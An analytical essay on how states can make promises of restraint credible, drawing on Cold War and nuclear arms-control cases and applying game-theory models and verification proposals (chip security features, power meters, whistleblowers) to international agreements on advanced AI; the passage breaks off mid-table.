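In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and accepted close inspection. The other countries lifted their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016. The United States was making a restraint commitment, because it could have reimposed its sanctions at any time and promised not to while Iran complied.

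Unlike the Budapest Memorandum, this deal had a procedure for punishing a breach. Any party could notify the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could bring them back with a veto. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic penalties, but it could restore only the sanctions on Iran and offered no way to penalise the United States.

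In March 2015, before the nuclear deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump campaigned against the deal, took office in January 2017, and abandoned it on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. Trump objected that some of those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles, but President Obama had accepted both in 2015. The balance of power between the two countries had hardly changed either, so this is a very clear example of a type shift.

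Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council said it had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later.

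Iran could at least resume the nuclear work it had stopped, because it had kept its expertise and stored its spare centrifuges. Ukraine could not get back the warheads it had sent to Russia. A government that expects a type shift can protect itself by offering only concessions it can take back and by collecting what it is owed before the next election.

### How long broken promises lasted

Six broken promises of restraint differ greatly in how long they held.

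| Promise | Years from promise to breach | What had changed | Were there warning signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | 0 | Nothing; the secret programme already existed | Few, because Moscow hid the programme |
| Germany: non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, 1939 | 1.8 | Germany had defeated France | Many, which Stalin dismissed |
| Soviet Union: test moratorium, 1958 | 2.8 | Talks had stalled and Berlin was in crisis | Some, but Moscow hid its preparations |
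| United States: Iran deal, 2015 | 2.8 | A new president | Yes, even before the deal was complete |
| United States: limits on arms sales to Taiwan, 1982 | 10 (Washington denies a breach) | The Soviet Union, the common enemy of the United States and China, was gone | Some; Taiwan had long wanted better fighters |
| Russia: Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | 19 | Russia was stronger and had a new leader | Some, from 1993 onwards |

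These cases cannot show how long a promise is likely to last. There are only six, and they were included because they failed. The table omits promises that states are still keeping, such as the current halt in testing, because they have no breach date. It is also easy, after a breach, to find something that changed beforehand. To learn how much a new leader endangers a promise, one would also have to count the new leaders who kept their predecessors' promises. The 3 percent a year in the earlier example is therefore an assumption, and the record does not support a good estimate.

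But a few cases are enough to disprove a general rule. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium under the same leader who had begun it, the United States left the Iran deal without any great change in relative power, and the Soviet biological programme needed neither change. A government that watches only its rival's elections, or only its rival's strength, could therefore fail to foresee a breach.

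### Whether anyone could trust a state with superintelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that any assurance could work once a state has artificial superintelligence (ASI). They write that "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them," and that an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. In the game, this means V_B is so large that no believable promise could bring *p* below the limit. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the same race and also finds a significant risk of war.

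Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. According to Delaney's summary of the proposal in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, this could include cyberattacks on data centres or even military strikes on them and their power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja want to make these threats more predictable through known steps of escalation, mutual inspection and talks about red lines. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues object that sabotage would leave a state about as badly off as stopping voluntarily, so the threat might not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily to protect its project.

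Patell and Guest respond that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. They concede that their measures would probably not reassure B completely if B were sure that A would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But B is likely to be unsure of both, so partial reassurance may be enough.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose B thinks A has only a one in five chance of ever gaining a decisive advantage. The risk B faces is now a fifth of *p*, so B can wait unless the chance that A is aggressive exceeds 50 percent. At 3 percent a year, that chance would take more than 22 years to pass 50 percent.

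This reply is convincing as long as the uncertainty lasts. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated AI research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, and that governments cannot stake their security on the assumption that it won't. If new evidence raised B's estimate from one in five to four in five, the limit on *p* would fall from 50 to 12.5 percent, and B would reach it in a little over four years.

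Deterrence can also make a promise easier to accept. If B is confident it could still sabotage A's project next year, B has less reason to do so today. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect deterrence to lead to enforceable agreements, and think wary states would refuse to halt development without a way to detect and stop violations.

Their objection is weaker against a limit on training. If B discovered a breach in time, it could resume its own programme or sabotage A's, and might lose only some ground in the race. If that loss were 20 instead of 100, going to war at a loss of 10 would be better for B only if the chance of a breach were above 50 percent.

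## Choose costs that make the promise believable

In the game between A and B, a bare promise fails because an aggressive state loses nothing by making or breaking it. A can try to fix this with a costly signal, an act that makes its promise more believable because A loses something by the act itself, or would lose something by breaking the promise. Whether the signal works depends on when A bears the loss and whether A can avoid it by keeping the promise.

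### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, such as punishment by voters. Or they can sink costs by spending up front, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this brings a greater risk of war.

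Real signals often combine sunk costs with tied hands. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens next, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that it also ties the government's hands, because a mobilised army is more likely to win and so the government has less reason to back down.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ in two ways. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately and cannot recover it, while a state with tied hands incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Varying these differences separately gives two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs.

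| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping its word spare it the cost? | Example outside AI | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it never pays | A president publicly promises to defend an ally | A president publicly promises never to use AI against another state's sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Paying for research on making AI models obey rules about sovereignty |
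| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base | Committing to fund that research for years |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers what it paid | Building bomb shelters, which reduce a state's losses if it carries out a threat to fight | Placing AI chips in another country, which can seize them after a breach |

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early attempt to apply these four kinds to AI. Its cases include government policy on military AI and companies' decisions about releasing models, such as Anthropic's choice to hold back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a comparable product. The study treats the revenue Anthropic risked losing as an installment cost. The delay was some evidence of the company's priorities at the time, but a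 company that planned to race later could also have afforded to wait.

Quek tested how people react to each kind of cost. In an online experiment, 1,707 American adults read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely the first country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. Quek varied the kind of cost and its size, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly".

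| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only if the cost was reducible. But even at cost 0, the four groups' ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone made a bigger difference than adding any of the costs did, except the largest reducible one. Quek also tested threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. Politicians, at least, seem to respond to such signals much as the public does. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon with members of Israel's parliament, found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a state seemed.

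### Why paying up front proves nothing

What persuades people may differ from what should persuade them. Patell and Guest work out what should persuade people by adding a signal of size *m* to the game. As before, each side loses *c* in a preventive war, and an aggressive A gains V_D by exploiting its advantage. Let *c* be 10 and V_D be 50, and suppose that B attacks if A sends no signal. A's payoffs are as follows, where V, A's gain from exploiting its advantage, is 50 if A is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained.

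| Kind of cost | B attacks despite the signal | B waits and A exploits its advantage | B waits and A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −10 | V − *m* | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −10 − *m* | V − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment cost | −10 | V − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible cost | −10 − *m* | V − *m* | 0 |

Once an aggressive A has paid a sunk cost of *m* and gained its advantage, it gets 50 − *m* by exploiting that advantage and −*m* by holding back. The difference is 50 however much A has paid, so A exploits the advantage. The payment could therefore reassure B only by revealing that A is restrained.

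Paying a cost cannot show B that A is restrained either. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, because the war would cost it 10. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the same war and go on to gain 50. It can therefore match any sum a restrained A would pay, so B learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

In a crisis, a state that cares a great deal about a disputed territory will sacrifice more than a bluffer to prove it, so a large sacrifice is evidence that it cares. This logic reverses when states try to show restraint, because the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being believed.

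### Penalties that restrain either kind of state

If A has tied its hands, it gets 0 by holding back and 50 − *m* by exploiting its advantage, where *m* is the penalty for breaking its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A holds back (by assumption, when the two payoffs are equal), so B can wait without knowing whether A is aggressive. A reducible cost of 50 has the same effect, because A forfeits this deposit if it breaks its promise. With a deposit, however, A loses 60 instead of 10 if B attacks anyway, so A should insist on getting the deposit back in that case.

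A large enough penalty also offers some protection against a type shift, because it would restrain leaders who turned aggressive after signing. Patell and Guest argue that a type shift can undo the arrangement, but their calculation assumes that a newly aggressive A would exploit its advantage, and a penalty of 50 is meant to prevent that. The arrangement still fails if the new leaders value domination at more than 50, or if a power shift makes the penalty less painful.

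Could B ever tell the two kinds of state apart? In the game so far it could not, because an aggressive A can always sign, hold back and get 0, which is better than a war. Patell and Guest therefore consider an aggressive A that loses *r* if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because B might then build powerful AI of its own. Such a state will refuse to sign only if war is at least as good for it as both alternatives:

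- signing and then exploiting its advantage, so 50 − *m* ≤ −10, which means *m* ≥ 60
- signing and then holding back, so −*r* ≤ −10, which means *r* ≥ 10

Under these conditions, only a restrained A signs. But this requires the aggressive A to be an unusual state that would choose war now over a peace in which it never dominates anyone. If a restrained A signed and later acquired the same fear, a penalty of 60 might no longer stop it. A drafter should therefore make a breach unprofitable for any government, rather than rely on the signature to show that a government is restrained.

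### Concessions that reveal good intentions

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, was more hopeful, finding that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the version of the theory in Kydd's 2005 book. In that version, two states meet twice and each time choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Each state knows its own intentions but not the other's.

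| Outcome in the second round | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, so a small α means low stakes. Let *t* be the probability each state assigns to the other being benign. If they met only once, a benign state would cooperate only if *t* were at least one half. If *t* were lower, even two benign states would not cooperate with each other.

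The first round can solve this if benign states cooperate in it and hostile ones do not. A hostile state that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round, whatever the other side does. In return it has a chance *t* of exploiting a benign partner in the second round, which is worth 2. Pretending does not pay if α is at least 2*t*. A benign state that cooperates gains α + 2 if its partner is benign and loses α if it is hostile, compared with defecting. Working this through, the two kinds of state behave differently when

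2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

If *t* is one third, the stakes of the first round must be between two-thirds and twice those of the second. Lower stakes let hostile states pretend to be benign while giving up little, and higher stakes frighten off benign states. A suitable level exists however little the states trust each other, but it gets harder to find as trust falls. If *t* is one tenth, for example, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25.

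Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them students, play this game for money. The theory predicted the direction of their behaviour well. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. But when players started with a trust of one third, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

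The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about what a hostile state gives up by pretending to be benign. In Kydd's model, a hostile state that cooperates gives up a chance to exploit its rival now, while a benign state has no wish to exploit anyone. In Patell and Guest's, A has nothing to exploit until AI gives it an advantage, so an aggressive A loses no more by showing restraint than a restrained A does. With their numbers, a concession would reveal A's intentions only if a restrained A lost no more than 10 by making it and an aggressive A lost at least 60. A would have to give up something that is useful mainly for conquest and that it could not quickly rebuild with the help of powerful AI.

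### The Soviet cuts of 1988

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered a concession of roughly this kind at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988), the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for the West to act. It would disband six tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from those countries. Across Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, it would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

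A Soviet leader would have needed these forces to invade Western Europe, and one with no plans to invade would lose much less by giving them up. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* put the six divisions at a third of the force that would lead an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* noted that Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault units trained to land troops and cross rivers, which looked to NATO particularly suited to attack.

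But the cuts exposed the Soviet Union to little danger. A British minister, William Waldegrave, welcomed them but told Parliament that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times (Hansard, 1988). Sceptics could also explain the cuts without assuming good intentions. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the pool of recruits was shrinking and that it was unclear whether Moscow would disband combat troops or construction brigades. The cuts would also save money. Gorbachev told his colleagues that November that the country was spending over twice as much on its military as the United States (National Security Archive, 2018).

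The same documents show that American officials struggled to believe him. Two weeks before the speech, US intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow would rather negotiate mutual cuts, and that it might try to pass off a reorganisation as a unilateral reduction. Brent Scowcroft, who became President Bush's national security adviser the next month, opposed an early summit and later described the speech as largely rhetorical. The National Security Archive argues that this caution wasted at least a year when arms reductions were possible. Stronger evidence of Soviet intentions came in late 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Soviet troops did not intervene to save them.

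The cuts were harder for a successor to reverse than any statement of Gorbachev's intentions. They angered Soviet officers, and the National Security Archive links that anger to the failed coup against him in August 1991. If the coup had succeeded, its leaders could have repudiated his speeches in a day, but they would have needed years to rebuild the disbanded tank divisions. A government that worries about who will lead its rival next should therefore prefer concessions that are slow to reverse.

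### The measures proposed for AI

Patell and Guest examine several ways for the United States to back a promise never to use AI to destroy another state. Some would make the United States lose more if it broke the promise, while others, called "foreclosure guarantees", would make breaking it impossible or very difficult. The last column shows how ready each one was as of early 2026.

| Measure | Kind of cost | Main weakness | Readiness |
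|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules in model specifications | Weak tying of hands; a foreclosure guarantee if models always obeyed | Whoever holds a model can retrain it | Possible now as a signal, not as a guarantee |
| Limits on covert action and war powers | Tying hands | Presidents can find ways around them | Needs only legislation, but similar bills have failed |
| Chips held in another country | Reducible cost | The forfeit may become too small | Needs little new technology, but has no close precedent |
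| Weapons that cannot strike first | Foreclosure guarantee | Either side might fool the sensors | Speculative |
| Automatic penalties | Tying hands | A false alarm could trigger them | Speculative |

A model specification is a developer's written description of how its AI should behave, which the developer can use in training. The government could have developers add a rule against helping to violate another country's sovereignty. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that follow a state's orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. This approach would let both states agree on the rule.

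Developers cannot yet make models obey such rules reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. B would also have to make sure that A had no secret model without the rule. A model that obeyed the rule could still invent a technology that people then used for an attack, or help build a successor without the rule. Chips that limit what they run might close some of these gaps, but their designers estimated in 2025 that the technology could take several years.

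Limiting a president's power to attack requires no new technology. American law requires the president to notify Congress's intelligence committees before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, however, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or give no advance notice and report afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase the two branches have long interpreted differently. Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed number of days. It could also insist on being consulted before any use of force against another state, so that a president who attacked without consulting Congress would face more anger at home.

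Such a law would need careful wording. A failed 2014 war powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and letting more members of Congress see the most secret weapons programmes. They warn that special rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons are coming. A later government could also change any of these rules.

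Holding chips abroad comes closest to the large forfeit that the game requires. A would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if A broke its promise. Chips are better than money because A can leave them there indefinitely. If the host had to return a cash deposit in 2035, an aggressive A could wait until 2036 to break its promise. The arrangement would also add a small amount of enforcement to a pledge that otherwise had none, because the host would be a third party able to punish a breach.

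But chips worth 50 to A today might be worth 5 once its AI could design better ones. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as A's economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more of, such as historical treasures. A might also take its chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and B at once, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on B. But a small host country might well hesitate to provoke A just after A had shown it could crush a major power.

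An "active shield" would be a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Electronic locks already prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, but they leave the government free to fire. An active shield would have to work even if its owner fed it false evidence of an attack or an enemy tried to hide a real one. Shields would also have to make up most of the owner's arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons.

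A limit on where a weapon works is simpler, since the weapon only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest imagine an intercontinental missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. That missile could not retaliate against the adversary either, so A would give up part of its deterrent.

Automatic penalties would damage A's own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres, if sensors detected that A had struck first. The penalty would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish A. But B could cripple A by faking evidence of a strike, so A would want an override, which it could also use to escape the penalty after actually striking first. A could also build new systems that the penalty could not shut down.

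The measures available now would probably impose a penalty much smaller than 50 on an aggressive A, but B does not need certainty. With the earlier figures, B will wait if the chance that A breaks its promise is at most 10 percent. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is aggressive, and that an aggressive A is equally likely to value domination at 10, 20 or 200. A combined penalty of 25 for a breach would deter A in the first two cases and leave a 6.7 percent risk of a breach, so B would wait. Doubling the penalty to 50 would not reduce the risk further, because an A that values domination at 200 would still break its promise.

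## Make compliance checkable

A penalty deters a breach only if somebody notices the breach. B would notice if A used AI to destroy it, but A could train a forbidden model in a data centre that B doesn't know about. A state thinking of cheating in secret will weigh the penalty by its chance of getting caught.

Let *d* be the probability that B detects a breach and imposes the penalty *m*, and let V_D now stand for what an aggressive A gains from the breach. A gets 0 by keeping its promise and V_D − *d* × *m* on average by breaking it, so it keeps the promise if

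*d* × *m* ≥ V_D

If V_D is 50, as before, a penalty of 50 is enough when detection is certain. It has to be 100 if B has an even chance of detecting the breach, and 500 if B has one chance in ten. Checking can therefore support a promise that nobody enforces, because parties that may have no way to create a larger penalty can still make a modest one more likely to follow a breach.

They also can't make up for poor detection with an enormous penalty, because false alarms would punish honest parties too. If B wrongly accuses an honest A with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *m* ≥ V_D. With *d* at 10 percent and *f* at 2 percent, the penalty has to be 625, and an honest A would lose 12.5 on average to false accusations. It would lose only 10 in a preventive war, so it would do better not to sign.

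Detection also has to lead to a response. NIPP, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect negotiations (NIPP, 2026). If B punishes only half the breaches it detects, the penalty has to double again.

### SALT II, watched from space

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and neither country ever ratified the treaty. But both governments said they would observe it as long as the other did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

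The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so the negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. They capped launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine tubes, because satellite photos can show a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its forces from them.

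| Limit | Soviet forces in 1979 | Soviet forces in 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads | About 600 | A few below the limit |
| 1,200 launchers for all missiles with multiple warheads | About 750 | A few below the limit |
| 2,250 launchers and bombers in total (2,400 until 1981) | 2,504 | At least 250 over the limit, by one critic's count |

The evidence for the first two rows comes from President Reagan, a critic of SALT II. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the treaty, and complained that it had let Soviet forces grow "to within a few launchers" of both limits (Reagan Library, 1986). He meant that the limits were too loose, but his figures also show that the Soviet Union had built up to them and stopped.

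The United States dismantled ageing Poseidon submarines to make room under the SALT II limits for B-52 bombers fitted with cruise missiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* recounts. On 28 November 1986 it deployed the 131st of these bombers without scrapping anything in exchange, exceeding the combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles.

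By then Washington had accused Moscow of several violations. A Defense Department paper attached to Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* lists five, including a forbidden new missile, encrypted test data and too many launchers and bombers overall. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (Holmes, 1985) put that total at least 250 over the limit. The Soviet Union had started with about that excess and never made the cuts. Moscow could answer that it owed no cuts under a treaty that had not entered into force.

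The new missile was harder to judge. The treaty let each side introduce one new type of land-based missile, and the Soviet Union declared the SS-24. It then tested another, the SS-25, and called it a modernisation of a missile from the 1960s. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that American intelligence was convinced the SS-25 was a second new type, but that the treaty defined "new type" imprecisely. The rules allowed an older missile to change in size by up to 5 percent, while American estimates of missile volumes were uncertain by about 10 percent, according to *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) concluded that Moscow was exploiting loopholes.

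The United States knew about the SS-25 from its first tests through its satellites and listening posts, but the rule required more precise measurements than those instruments could provide. A compute cap would have the same problem if a state claimed to be 20 percent under the limit and inspectors could estimate its training run's compute only to within a factor of two.

SALT II does not prove that monitoring caused the restraint. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* points out that the United States did not reach any of the limits until 1985, so for most of the period it gave up nothing. The Soviet Union may also have stopped near 820 because it had all the launchers it wanted. But the United States did scrap submarines to stay within the limits, and it could at least tell from monitoring that the Soviet Union was not far exceeding them.

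### The Biological Weapons Convention, watched by nobody

The Biological Weapons Convention, a binding 1972 treaty, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, members share information voluntarily and consult each other about suspected violations, but they don't admit inspectors. A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

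The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after joining the convention, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but they had no right to visit the laboratory and could not prove it. The Defense Department's 1986 paper still lists the convention among the agreements Moscow had broken.

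Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied that it existed. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

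Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. It had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The convention's history does not show that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme. Equipment that grows anthrax for a weapon can also grow it for a vaccine. UN inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

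SALT II and the Biological Weapons Convention differed in more than monitoring, since missile silos are also much easier to find than laboratories. Together they still show that ratifying a treaty is neither necessary for compliance nor enough to secure it. An AI pledge could resemble either one, depending on what has to be checked. Counting a giant data centre's buildings and power lines is like counting silos, while finding out what its chips are computing is more like inspecting a vaccine factory.

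### Why states refuse inspectors

In July 2001, the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American negotiators said inspectors would fail to catch cheats and put military and commercial secrets at risk.

Coe and Vaynman think this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state might arm in secret and its rival tries to detect it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal without inspections is possible if

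[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt before it succeeds. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if the rival punishes it, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

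Faster cheating calls for much closer monitoring. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and *k* is 1. If cheating has a 5 percent chance of success in each period, the rival needs to detect at least 16 percent of attempts. If the chance is 10 percent, the rival needs to detect at least 39 percent.

Inspections raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if they had no other effect, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

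Their starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted such inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses.

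The conflict between inspection and secrecy depends on what other secrets are near the thing inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare banning the production of nuclear material, which takes place at a few large plants, with banning its use in making bombs, which could happen at any military base. AI is harder to inspect without exposing secrets because the model itself may be the secret. An inspector can't leave a factory with a missile, but one who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished product.

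### What inspectors would have to establish about AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that states declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The state really did the computing it declared.
- The declared models, data and code obey the agreed rule, such as a limit on training compute.
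- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no undeclared data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one.

A cheat will choose whichever of these is easiest to fake, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, *d* is 0.2. With V_D at 50, the penalty would have to be 250.

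Without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a data centre's computers can learn essentially nothing about what they are computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three that rely on devices and three that rely on people. They think each could eventually work on its own if states fully developed it.

| Method | Claim it checks | What the other side learns | Readiness | What it could miss |
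|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips ran the declared model and code | Ideally only whether the work passed agreed tests | Some chips have basic versions, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them | Older or altered chips, and chips in hidden sites |
| Taps on the network between chips | The data passing between chips fits the declared work | Potentially the model and its data, unless a secure computer analyses the traffic | Needs development, but some versions would fit existing chips | Work that stays within one chip, and sites without taps |
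| Power meters and other sensors | The declared work accounts for all the computing done | Patterns of activity, plus samples of work for rechecking | Technical problems remain, but sensors would fit existing chips | Small jobs within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any of the four claims | Whatever the employee discloses, including unrelated secrets | Could start now | A project with a few loyal staff |
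| Interviews with staff | Any of the four claims | Whatever the questions draw out | Could start now | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Any of the four claims, especially that no site is hidden | Whatever the agency can obtain without consent | In use now | Well-hidden work; the findings may also be hard to show to others |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains how devices could check a training run without exposing the model. As the run proceeds, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings calculated from the data. A string reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can later substitute different data that match it. The state being checked then sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings,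 run the other side's secret tests, and release only the results.

The commitments could come from "confidential computing", a feature of some recent chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's. They could also come from new devices in the network, which Harack and colleagues think might take only months of concentrated work to build and install. New features inside chips would take years to spread. Proving that those features had no hidden purpose would also be hard, because nobody can examine an entire finished advanced chip without destroying it.

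An article in Lawfare argues that confidential computing is probably good enough to begin with, citing a pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. But those partners were cooperating, whereas two rival governments would each have to assume that the other's best hackers were attacking the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms treaty proposals rely on, including compute meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a state trained a model, do not yet exist at the standard governance requires. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing is not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

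For now, a government would have to rely mainly on people and spies. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should rest on staff alone, though they see interviews and whistleblowers as a useful second check. Combining methods helps a lot if they fail for different reasons. One method that catches 40 percent of breaches requires a penalty of 125. Three independent methods that each catch 40 percent would together catch 78 percent, which lowers the required penalty to 64. In practice the methods may be less independent, because a government that fakes its power readings will probably also choose staff who keep quiet.

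Chinese and American researchers have begun to work on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods above fit naturally into these categories, with interviews and whistleblowers under oversight, cryptographic commitments and re-run samples under proof, and chip features, taps and sensors under infrastructure.

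| Approach, sorted this way | Claim it checks best | What it reveals | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
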